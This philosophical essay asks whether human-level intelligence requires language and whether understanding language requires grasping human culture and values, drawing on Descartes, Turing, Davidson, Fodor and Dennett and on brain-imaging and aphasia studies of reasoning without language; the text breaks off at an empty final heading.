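# Does human-level intelligence require language, and does understanding language require grasping human culture and values?

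## The two claims and what their terms mean

People often combine two claims about language and thought into one argument. The necessity claim is that human-level intelligence requires understanding language. Human-level intelligence here means the ability to learn and do roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Language means natural language, the kind people speak or sign, such as Spanish or Japanese Sign Language, as opposed to mathematics or computer code. The culture claim is that understanding language as people do requires grasping human culture and values. Grasping a value means knowing what it requires and applying it correctly, as distinct from holding it, which means being motivated by it.

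If human-level intelligence requires language, and language requires a grasp of human values, then anything with human-level intelligence grasps human values, whether it is a person, an alien or a machine. This argument is valid if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, but several of them ("intelligence", "requires" and "understanding") have more than one meaning.

### Speech as the mark of a mind

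In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a real human being from a machine built to look and move like one. The first test is whether it can use words to answer whatever people say in its presence. Even the dullest person can do this, but he thought a machine never could, though it might cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain spot. The second test is whether it can act well in every kind of situation. Descartes argued that a machine might beat people at many tasks but would fail at others, because a mechanism needs a special arrangement for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that can be used on any occasion.

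He then applied the tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf invent signs of their own. He concluded that animals that never manage to speak have no reason at all, since speaking requires very little.

This comes close to the necessity claim, but Descartes treats speech as the outward effect of reason, not as something reason depends on. He thinks a creature that had reason would find some way to express it. Nothing in the passage implies that language is part of reasoning, and his example of deaf signers suggests that it isn't, since they presumably had thoughts to express before they had signs for them.

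Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed conversation as a test for machines. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Machines have since done much better than that. According to Johnson, in a Turing test that UC San Diego researchers reported in March 2025, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. GPT-4.5 is a language model, a neural network trained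 mainly to predict text.

Playing the game well takes more than grammar. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks whether "a winter's day" would do in place of "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet. The witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator brings up Christmas and Dickens's Mr. Pickwick, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day rather than a special one. These answers require some knowledge of English weather and novels, and a sense of what flatters people.

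Yet Turing did not hold the necessity claim. He granted the very strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that the machine would lose the game. He treated passing as sufficient evidence of thought, but not as necessary for it. He also recommended trying both chess and teaching a machine to understand and speak English as starting points. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev argue in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* that his paper nonetheless led generations of researchers to pursue machine intelligence through language, and they doubt that this is the right approach.

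Most disputes over the imitation game are about whether skill with language is sufficient for intelligence, not whether it is necessary. In the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeated a long-standing objection that a large enough look-up table could handle any typed exchange, yet nobody would call it intelligent. If he is right, skill with language is not sufficient for intelligence. It could still be necessary, since disproving that would take an example of something intelligent that lacks language.

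### What counts as human-level intelligence

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that two dozen prominent psychologists gave differing answers in a 1986 survey, and that in 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". He finds that such definitions mix the skills an agent already has with its ability to acquire new ones. The psychologist Raymond Cattell had made a similar distinction between crystallized abilities, such as vocabulary, which rest on what a person has learned, and fluid abilities, such as solving an unfamiliar puzzle, which depend on it very little. Pothos and Widdows (2026), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that fluid abilities decline with age while crystallized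 ones grow.

The necessity claim looks much stronger for knowledge than for skill at new problems. People acquire accumulated knowledge largely through words. Pothos and Widdows tie human achievement to "communities of knowledge", in which everyone benefits from things that only others know, and they credit language, above all written language, with making such communities possible on a global scale. Skill at new problems depends less obviously on language. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle worlds that tests this skill while avoiding language and outside knowledge. Players get no instructions and have to explore to discover the goal and how the world behaves. People can solve all of the puzzles, but they may talk silently through every move, so their success does not show that they solve them without language.

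Some definitions make language a requirement for human-level intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", scored across ten domains worth 10% each. Reading and writing make up one domain, so a system without language cannot score above 90%, however well it does at on-the-spot reasoning, which is a separate domain. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also include reading comprehension, which they say requires mastery of at least one language, and they propose adults with an upper secondary education as the human baseline. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the puzzle tests, requires only that a system match the learning efficiency of humans.

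The necessity claim is worth arguing about only if reading is set aside, since a mind without language would do badly at reading. The question is then whether something with no language at all could do mathematics, design a bridge, plan an expedition and pick up new trades as well as people do. "Human-level intelligence" here means that broad ability, both to learn and to do, and its definition needs the word "roughly". Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argue in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, quoted by Daily Nous, that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and that nobody needs one to see that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

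### Three readings of "requires"

In each of the two claims, "require" can have any of three senses. A triangle requires three sides by definition, a frog requires an earlier tadpole stage, and crossing the Atlantic requires a ship or a plane as a practical means.

On the strictest reading, the nature of thought itself makes it impossible for any mind to think at the human level without language, as the philosopher Donald Davidson argued. On a weaker, developmental reading, a mind needs language to develop human-level intelligence but might keep that intelligence if it later lost language. The practical reading is a forecast that nobody will in fact reach human-level intelligence without language. Another way may exist, but perhaps it would take too long, or too much of what people know is expressed in words.

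| Reading | Evidence that would refute the necessity claim | Evidence that would refute the culture claim |
|---|---|---|
| No possible mind could do without it | A mind that thinks at the human level with no working language, even if it once had one | A speaker who understands language as people do with no grasp of human values, even if that speaker once had it |
| A mind cannot develop without it | A mind that reached the human level with no language at any stage, or proof that one could | A learner who came to understand language as people do with no grasp of human culture at any stage, or proof that one could |
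| In practice nobody will get there without it | An actual person or machine that reached the human level with no language at any stage | An actual person or machine that came to understand language as people do with no grasp of human culture at any stage |

Evidence that refutes the practical reading also refutes the other two, since whatever has happened is possible. The reverse does not hold. If an adult lost all language to a stroke and still reasoned as before, that case would refute the strict reading but not the developmental one, because the adult grew up talking.

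Helen Keller, who comes up often in this debate, refutes none of the three, because she lacked sight and hearing but had language. Efimov and colleagues recount that she lost both senses at nineteen months and became a noted author and lecturer. For Turing, her example showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

How the two claims are read also limits what follows from combining them. If one claim holds strictly and the other only in practice, the conclusion holds only in practice. If the claim that human-level intelligence requires language is about how intelligence develops, the conclusion is only that anything with human-level intelligence once understood language, and so once grasped human values, though it may since have lost both.

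### Four degrees of involvement with a culture

People can grasp a culture to many different degrees, from having read a guidebook about it to belonging to it. Suppose someone invites a colleague to dinner on Saturday, and the colleague says, "I've got an early start on Sunday." Literally, the reply is only about Sunday morning, but most English speakers would take it as a refusal.

A listener can infer the refusal from the report by knowing a few facts. Dinners run late, early risers want their sleep, and people in this circle seldom just say no; they give a reason and let the host draw the conclusion. Knowing such facts is the lowest degree of involvement, and a visitor could learn them from a book.

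Applying the norms correctly also takes judgment, because the host has to choose a reply. The host should say "What a shame, another time" rather than ask when the alarm will go off. If the colleague adds, "but I'd love to see the new apartment," the excuse may be a request for an earlier dinner. If the host has to give a caterer a head count, a blunt question becomes acceptable. Nobody could list every such case in advance, and someone who handles new ones well has more than a description of the norm.

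An etiquette columnist might manage that much for a society she had never lived in. Taking part in the practice means giving and receiving invitations, feeling let down by a refusal, and taking the blame for a clumsy one. Participants also sustain the norm and can change it. If enough hosts started to answer indirect refusals with "So is that a no?", people would soon have little reason to refuse indirectly.

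Holding the values goes beyond knowing the facts and applying the norms. The convention reflects a concern to spare the host embarrassment, and a guest who shares that concern would look for a gentle way to decline even if being blunt had no consequences for the guest. A con artist in the same social circle might know the facts and apply the norms flawlessly without caring about any of it.

The degrees do not always come in that order. A newcomer may care a great deal about her host's feelings and show it with a prompt, honest no, as is customary where she grew up. Her case also shows that norms belong to particular groups. The necessity claim requires only one language, so the chain could show at most that intelligence requires grasping the values that go with one language, and those may be much narrower than "human values".

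Recent AI frameworks make some of the same distinctions. Burnell and colleagues classify social-cultural knowledge under memory and appropriate responses in social situations under social cognition. They place alignment with human values outside their ten faculties, among a system's "propensities", or what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues give culture 2% of the total score, for questions such as who the president of the United States is, which test little more than factual knowledge. The witness in Turing's sonnet exchange goes beyond such knowledge by correctly judging what makes a compliment, though its answers don't depend on wanting to flatter anyone.

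Grasping a value, as defined above, takes knowledge and correct application. It does not take membership or commitment.

### Where the chain can break

The argument also works only if "understanding language" means the same thing both times it appears. The meaning may differ, since only the culture claim includes the phrase "as people do."

If "understanding language" means something different in each claim, both may be true without showing that human-level intelligence brings human values. Suppose it means fluent use in the necessity claim, which is following what people write and giving relevant answers, and full participation in the culture claim, which is the understanding of someone who lives among the speakers and takes part in their lives. A mind with human-level intelligence would then use language fluently, but it could do so without that participation, and so could lack the values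 that participation brings.

One repair is to use "language" to mean participation in a practice in both claims. The culture claim then becomes close to true by definition, since nobody takes part in a practice for long without grasping its norms. But the necessity claim then implies that no mind could match human abilities unless it belonged to a human community, which is hard to believe. In a passage that a commenter at Daily Nous reproduces, Chen and his co-authors remark that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien communicating by radio. Such an alien might have learned a human language well without ever belonging to a human community.

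The alternative is to mean fluent use in both claims. This keeps the necessity claim in its most plausible form, but defenders of the culture claim must then show that fluency alone brings a grasp of values. The dinner invitation example partly supports them. If the host took the remark about an early start only as information about Sunday, and then asked what time to expect his guest, most people would think him not quite fluent, however good his grammar. Ordinary fluency seems to include some knowledge of a culture and some skill with its norms.

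How much it includes is harder to say, and Efimov and colleagues report a relevant dispute over language models. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that language itself gives access to culture and can make up for missing senses. Melanie Mitchell, also an AI researcher, answered that understanding language requires understanding the world, which a machine cannot gain from language alone. If Agüera y Arcas is right, a system that learned enough language would also learn much of the culture, and the repaired chain might hold, at least in practice. If Mitchell is right, a machine could use language fluently without understanding it, so its fluency would not be evidence that it had grasped anyone's values.

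## Philosophical arguments that thought requires language

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern argument for the strictest reading of the claim that human-level intelligence requires language. He concluded something even stronger, that a creature without language has no thoughts at all, not even simple ones about cats and trees. He made the case in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and again in *Rational Animals* (1982).

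Davidson uses "thoughts" to mean beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude toward something that could be true or false, such as that the gun is loaded. Davidson holds that a thinker must be able to interpret what others say, but he does not equate thinking with silent talking, and he allows that people have thoughts for which no words exist. His view conflicts with that of Descartes, who saw speech as only the outward sign of reason, and with that of Paul Grice, who took complex thought to come before language, as *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (Bar-On, 2019) explains.

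Davidson's argument has three premises:

1. A creature can have one belief only if it has many related beliefs.
2. It can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be wrong.
3. It can have the concept of belief only if it can interpret the speech of others.

He also thinks that desires, hopes and fears depend on beliefs, so he concludes that a creature that cannot interpret speech has none of these either.

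### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson took his main example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbor's cat, which runs toward an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs to the oak and barks up at it. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

Davidson asks exactly which belief the dog has. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and it may be the tree the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so these are different beliefs, but it is hard to see what would settle which one the dog holds. One could avoid choosing a description by saying only that the dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson answers that the dog must still think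 of the oak in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. It need not have any particular one of these beliefs, but unless it has a good number of them, there is no reason to say its belief is about a tree.

Beliefs plausibly come in webs, but this alone does not show that belief requires language. A dog might have a small web in which an oak smells a certain way, blocks the path and lets cats escape. English might have no exact sentence for what the dog believes, but that would be a limit on English rather than on the dog. Davidson concedes that these considerations suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, adds that it would be a fallacy to infer that beliefs need language because both have precise content.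 The inference works only if nothing except language can have precise content.

Behavior alone may also fail to show what someone thinks. A man who takes an apple rather than a pear may want the apple, or the red one, or whatever is on his left. Repeated tests would rule out some of these explanations, but Davidson thinks that without speech too many would remain. Even so, a belief that is hard to identify may still exist. Roskies suggests that sensible, predictable behavior could be evidence of belief, just as the rash that often comes with Lyme disease is evidence of the disease, even though some patients never get it and other conditions cause it too.

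In *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, Couto (2022) argues that Davidson was only a skeptic, claiming that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. Davidson's essays do not fit this reading well. In *Thought and Talk*, he describes the problem of evidence, remarks that this may be all anyone can say against thought in speechless creatures, and then says he disagrees. In the later essay, he writes that thought requires a very complex pattern of behavior, which only creatures with language have. Couto also cites a line in which Davidson calls something a proposal that nobody need accept, but that line is about a different theory, on which having a thought is just being disposed to utter certain sentences.

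### The idea of being wrong

Davidson's argument depends most on the premise that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Without it, he could show at most that a creature needs language to think about beliefs, which Malcolm readily accepted. Malcolm held that the dog believes the cat is in the oak but is not aware of believing it.

Davidson defends the premise with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice the difference between what he believed and what he now believes, which requires believing that his earlier belief was false. Merely ceasing to believe in the coin isn't enough. Davidson then claims that having any belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being capable of this kind of surprise.

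This last claim is open to doubt. A dog that digs for a bone and finds nothing might lose one belief and gain another without thinking that it had been wrong. Davidson's argument requires such a creature to be impossible, not merely different from people. Roskies objects that Davidson has the order backwards, since a creature presumably has to be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them.

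Davidson's underlying worry is how to tell beliefs from useful reactions. Someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy a plane and believes that turning left will help. The explanation might predict the path well and still be false. He thinks people may be making the same mistake about dogs, even if they have no better way to explain what dogs do. In a passage that Couto quotes, Davidson compares toilet training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither learns a concept.

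The missile example also shows a gap between Davidson's conclusion and the necessity claim. He grants that a creature with no beliefs could tell colors and shapes apart, acquire skills and extend old responses to new cases, and he sets no limit on how far such abilities could go. If a device without beliefs could design bridges and learn new trades as well as people do, it would have human-level intelligence, whatever Davidson said about its mind. To reach the necessity claim, he would have to add that only creatures with beliefs can do all this. That is plausible for long-range planning, but he does not argue for it.

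Davidson accepted that behavior without speech could in principle be evidence of thought. The philosopher Donald Weiss had imagined Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur finds a new metal, heats it and fails to hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected to the story's loaded vocabulary but agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had both beliefs and reflective thoughts.

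Roskies uses this concession against him. She asks what "the concept of belief" means and finds that the argument fails on each reading:

- On a demanding reading, it means understanding that someone can hold a false belief. Many psychologists think children reach this understanding at about four, yet two-year-olds and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be absurd to deny that they have beliefs. Other psychologists think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, in which case the concept doesn't need language.
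- On an undemanding reading, it means grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. This fits the example of the coin, but infants too young to talk already look longer when a hidden toy seems to have vanished.
- An intermediate reading requires the ability to credit others with mental states that represent the world. Roskies admits that the evidence is weakest here, but says Davidson gives no reason to think belief requires this ability.

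She says the argument looks convincing only if the meaning shifts partway through, from an undemanding one when discussing what belief requires to a demanding one when discussing what requires language.

Roskies is persuasive on the demanding reading, because talking toddlers plainly have beliefs. On the undemanding reading, her case depends on what the infants' longer looks mean. She suggests that an infant need only compare a mental image with the scene in front of it and trust what it sees. But a thermostat also compares two values and acts on the difference, and Davidson would deny that either the thermostat or the infant thinks "I was wrong." He would then have to say what more that thought requires, and why a three-year-old has it and an infant does not.

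### Why speech should matter

Davidson links the concept of belief to speech through an analogy with measuring distance. A person fixed to one spot can tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is. If she can move, she can work out the distance by sighting the tree from two places, a method called triangulation. Davidson thinks the idea of an objective world comes from a similar triangle, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other. Language connects the two creatures, like the line between the two places from which the tree is sighted.

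*Donald Davidson*, a set of lecture notes by Murphy, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to react to the other's scream as it would to the lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other witnesses the mistake. In time they might develop a response to mistakes, a crude way of saying "That's not true." A lone monkey might make the same error and suffer for it, but could never realize that it had given a wrong signal.

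Roskies objects that joint action or some other form of communication might serve the same purpose as speech. This seems to be the case for Murphy's monkeys, which correct each other without anything like sentences. Roskies also objects that a creature must already see its partner as part of the outside world before the partner can help it discover that an outside world exists. Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that communication is the only way to arrive at the contrast between belief and truth. He says only that he can't think of another.

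Davidson still held this view in later essays. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he maintained that thought requires the concept of error, and that only creatures in communication with others can have the concept of objective truth. He also applied this to Turing's test, arguing that good answers show that a machine has the grammar of a language, but not that it means anything by its words. To judge whether it does, in his view, an interpreter has to see what in their shared world causes the machine's answers. The machine also needs a history of interacting with people and things.

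Davidson claims that every possible thinker must have language at every moment, but his main support for this claim concerns development. Even if triangulation explains how a creature first gets the idea of being wrong, it gives no reason to think that an adult who already has the idea would lose it if she lost her language.

### A language before the first language

Jerry Fodor argued instead that language depends on thought, because learning a first language already takes thought. His book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived the medieval idea that people think in an inner code with sentence-like structure. William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of this idea in about 1323, according to *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the code to the machine language of a computer. It is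 distinct from languages such as English or Japanese, and Fodor held that all humans share it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*.

Fodor's argument starts from what it takes to learn a word. A child who hears "tree" has to work out what the word applies to. She might guess that it applies to tall plants with trunks, and check the guess against how adults use the word. But to make that guess, she must already be able to think about tall plants with trunks. If she could do so only in a language she had learned, the same question would arise about how she learned that language, and so on without end. She must therefore have a medium of thought that she never had to learn. Fodor also concluded that this medium must already be able to express anything she will ever learn to say, because learning each word requires a guess that captures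 its meaning.

That further conclusion is hard to believe, since it implies that infants have the means to think about mortgages and carburetors. The argument for it also assumes that people learn every word by guessing at its meaning. A child might instead learn "if" and "or" by learning which inferences they allow, without first having an inner equivalent. Learning a language could then add logical structure to her thought. These objections don't refute the modest part of the argument, because a child who could not think could not begin to work out what words mean.

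According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Wittgenstein's argument against private languages poses little threat to the language of thought hypothesis. Wittgenstein was considering a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. An inner code that all people share, and that has symbols for trees and cats, is not private in that sense.

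If Fodor is right, Davidson confused two kinds of language. As Roskies observes, thought might require an internal language but not a public one, and animals with an inner code would then have beliefs even though they cannot talk. Davidson could answer that the child does not make guesses. In a passage Couto quotes, Davidson describes a learner who at first just makes sounds that a teacher rewards, and whose responses count as thoughts only once they become complex enough. They disagree about whether learning first words takes hypotheses or only trained responses. Fodor seems to be right about later words, which a child can pick up with little or no reward, but by then she already has some language.

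### Thinking about the world and thinking about thoughts

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez rejects Davidson's conclusion but still gives language a large role. He argues that animals and infants can have real beliefs and desires about the things around them, and that these explain their behavior. But Roskies reports that he thinks creatures without language are limited in what they can represent and infer.

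The main limit on thought without language is that a creature can think about the world but not about its own thoughts. Bermúdez argues that to examine a thought, a thinker has to put it into a form she can consciously consider, and that only sentences provide such a form. On this view, Malcolm's dog could believe that the cat was in the oak and drop that belief on seeing the cat in the maple. But it could not ask itself whether a rustle in the leaves had been good evidence, or whether one of its beliefs followed from another.

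His position may support the necessity claim better than any of the others. He holds that dogs can think, but mathematicians and engineers constantly ask whether a conclusion follows and what would show it to be false. If asking those questions requires language, no possible mind could reach the human level without it, and the strict reading still stands even though Davidson's argument fails.

Roskies notes that the philosopher Robert Lurz has questioned whether Bermúdez's limits necessarily hold. An engineer can compare two diagrams and see that one leaves out a load, and a mathematician can check a proof written entirely in symbols. If diagrams or symbols can also express a thought in a form that a person can examine, then reflection needs some external medium but not natural language. People who use such notations have nearly always learned to talk first, so their success doesn't show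 that a mind could reflect using notation alone.

### Words as tools

Daniel Dennett doubted that argument alone could settle whether thought requires language. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994), he warns that a philosopher might define her terms carefully, prove that mathematical thoughts are impossible without mathematical language, and then learn that mathematical intelligence does not depend on such thoughts. He asks instead what words add to a mind that already has some abilities.

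Dennett sorts creatures by how they find good actions. Some inherit their behavior, and natural selection removes the ones that behave badly. Others learn by trial and error, which works unless an early error kills them. Cleverer creatures first try out actions in an inner model of the world, which, in Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead." At the next level, creatures fill that inner model with tools that others have made, and he counts words among the most important of these tools. In this account, foresight comes before language, and language greatly extends it.

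Words help people control what they think about. Dennett asks his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. They can do so at once because he has told them to, and people can also prompt themselves in this way. Dennett wonders whether a chimpanzee that knew men, ropes and dustbins could ever combine them into the same scene. Like Darwin, he finds it plausible that long trains of thought need verbal reminders to keep them from wandering.

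Words also let people go back over their mistakes. Dennett compares them to high-speed photography, which allowed scientists to study fast events at leisure. A person who has described what she did can review the description in any order to find the step that went wrong, and she can ask others to check it. Dennett allows that chimpanzees may be natural psychologists, but points out that they never compare notes. He thinks human understanding would be just as limited if each person had to work everything out alone.

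He thinks it very likely that no creature without language could grasp any of the ideas in his lecture. This is a conjecture, and he presents much of his case as questions about what chimpanzees could do. Some of the benefits he describes also come from having a community and keeping records, which are easier with language but distinct from it.

Andy Clark's claim is more modest. According to Roskies, he suggests that symbols for abstract things let people treat their own thoughts as objects and work on them. A label can make a hard problem easier by replacing a complicated pattern with a simple item. For example, to judge whether a pair of cups and a pair of shoes are alike in both being matching pairs, someone has to compare two relations. If she puts a token meaning "same" beside each pair, she only has to see that the two tokens match. Chimpanzees that have learned such tokens can do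 tasks like this that untrained ones fail. The tokens had no grammar, so the advantage came from labels rather than a full language.

### Which positions experiments can test

The philosophers disagree partly because they are asking about different abilities.

| Philosopher | What needs natural language | Reading of "requires" that this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Any belief or desire | Strict, though his main support concerns development |
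| Fodor | No kind of thought in principle | None, though language might still be needed in practice |
| Bermúdez | Thinking about one's own thoughts, and the reasoning that depends on it | Strict, if human-level intelligence includes such reasoning |
| Dennett | Probably most of what people think about | Developmental |
| Clark | Nothing strictly, but labels make some problems much easier | At most practical |

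Dennett's and Clark's positions are the easiest to test, because researchers can give labels to some learners but not others and compare how they do on the same problem. Dennett also proposes letting a chimpanzee watch once as a person opens a door by stamping three times, turning in a circle and pressing two buttons at the same time. The chimpanzee would then have to open the door itself. The routine has to be new to the chimpanzee, because animals can do impressive things by following fixed routines. For example, beavers build dams partly because they hate the sound of running water, and when a researcher played that sound through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered them with mud.

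Evidence from people without language is harder to interpret. Dennett accepts that a man who temporarily loses all his words may go on acting sensibly, but compares this to barefoot waterskiing, which is possible only briefly and only after preparing with skis. He raises a similar doubt about deaf people who have never learned a language, since their brains may have structures that evolved because their ancestors talked. If he is right, even an intelligent person who had never learned a language would not show that intelligence could have arisen in a species that never had one.

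The limits Bermúdez places on thought without language can be partly tested. A creature without language that checked its own evidence, or corrected a faulty inference rather than just a failed action, would refute them. Not finding such a creature would support him only weakly, because animals might lack these abilities for some other reason. Any sign of reasoning in infants who do not yet understand words supports Fodor's modest claim, but it would not show that they reason in an inner code structured like sentences.

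Experiments bear least on Davidson's argument. They can show whether a creature without language notices that something has gone wrong, but he could always reply that it reacted without believing anything. Couto gives the example of young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call and seem to improve after adults correct them. On her reading of Davidson, observation could not reveal whether the monkeys recognize an error or merely adjust their behavior. If only speech could count as evidence of belief, animal behavior could not refute his view, but the view also would not predict what a creature without language would be unable to do.

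## Reasoning in adults who have lost language

An adult who lost all language and still reasoned as well as before would refute the strict reading of the necessity claim, and some people with brain damage come close to this. They have aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language that usually follows a stroke in the left half of the brain. Aphasia ranges from trouble finding words to an almost complete loss of language. Researchers test what reasoning people with severe aphasia can still do, and scan healthy people to see whether the brain's language areas become active during reasoning.

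Brain scans and brain damage provide different kinds of evidence. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany the activity of nearby brain cells, so it can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. A woman solving a number puzzle in a scanner might name each number to herself, which would activate her language areas, even if she could solve the puzzle just as well without naming them. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) argues that no improvement in scanning can remove this limitation.

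Brain damage can show whether a task depends on a particular brain area. If someone has lost the area and can still do the task, the task does not need that area. Failure is harder to interpret, because a stroke kills whatever tissue relied on the blocked blood vessel. A patient who can neither speak nor solve puzzles may have lost two separate abilities that rely on neighboring areas.

### Locating the language network

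The language network is a set of brain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to words and grammar. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, explain that it responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to made-up words. This pattern holds whether people listen, read or watch signing, and the network is also active when they speak or write. This makes it a good place to look for language in thought, since a sentence thought silently would still have words and grammar.

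The language network lies in a slightly different place in each person, close to areas with other functions, so researchers locate it separately in each volunteer. The volunteer reads sentences and strings of made-up words in the scanner, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as that person's language network. The researchers then measure how those areas respond while the volunteer does something else.

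### Rules, syllogisms and patterns

Kean, Fung and colleagues applied this method to logic in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (July 2026). They scanned 29 adults, and either 17 or 23 of them did each logic task.

One task was to find a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7. The rule might copy the last number to the front, or it might copy the second. A new list, 8, 6, 3, distinguishes these guesses, because copying the last number gives 3, 8, 6, 3 and copying the second gives 6, 8, 6, 3. The participant typed an answer, learned whether it was right and got another list. Other rules added 2 to every number, removed repeated numbers or rotated the list by three places. After eight lists, the researchers revealed the rule in a diagram and asked the participant to apply it twice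 more. Comparing brain activity before and after the rule was revealed separates finding a rule from reading digits and using a rule.

Participants judged whether the conclusions of easy and hard syllogisms followed. In an easy one, large blocks are never yellow and this block is large, so it isn't yellow. A hard one starts from the same rule, but this block is yellow, so it isn't large. Half of the problems used nonsense words ("If the tep is ag") so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about blocks. In the third task, participants picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns, which took only a glance in the easy versions.

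| Comparison | Extra response of the language network (% signal change) | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences over made-up words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule over applying it | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hard over easy syllogisms | −0.04 | No |
| Hard over easy patterns | 0.15 | No |

Finding a rule affected the language network, but the effect was only about a sixth as large as that of sentences. Even while people searched for rules, the network responded no more than it did to made-up words. Syllogisms activated it strongly, as expected for problems written in sentences, but harder deductions did not activate it more than easier ones.

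Comparing easy and hard syllogisms would not reveal logical work that the language network did equally for both. The network seems unlikely to do such work, because it responded about as strongly to the syllogisms as to sentences of similar length with no logic in them.

Finding rules and judging patterns activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Hard syllogisms activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas. Logical reasoning therefore seems to involve several systems outside the language network.

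### Two men with severe aphasia

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with large lesions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. S.A., who was 78, had lost his language at 45, and G.S., who was 50, had lost his at 48. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great trouble working out who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

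They did the number task on paper. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed reliably from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard matrix test, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern from five options, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, which puts both men in roughly the top 4%.

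The number task also bears on José Luis Bermúdez's view that thinkers need sentences to examine their own thoughts. To find a rule, a person has to make a guess, test it against a new list and replace it if it fails. According to Michalowski, in the MIT news article *Separating logic and language*, the two men could also convey their rules by gesture or in a sketch. G.S. drew a rule that reversed the numbers. He seems to have put a thought into a form he could inspect, using a drawing instead of a sentence. Bermúdez could answer that the men changed their guesses without thinking about them as guesses, but he would then have to explain what G.S. was doing when he drew the rule.

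The evidence comes from only two patients. Kean and colleagues say that such profound loss of language is rare, and that milder cases would prove less because those patients might reason with whatever language they had left. Even one clear case would be enough to refute the strict reading of the necessity claim. A more serious gap is that the men could not do the syllogisms, which were in words. The matrix test requires some deduction to eliminate wrong options, but it mixes this with guessing at rules. There is also no record of how well the men did such puzzles before their injuries, so they may have been better at them then.

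The paper's title borrows Jerry Fodor's phrase for the inner code he believed people think in. The results support his claim that people don't think in a natural language such as English or Japanese, but they don't show that people think in a sentence-like code. Kean and colleagues list alternatives, including templates drawn from past experience and mental models that work like imagined scenes.

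### The wider case

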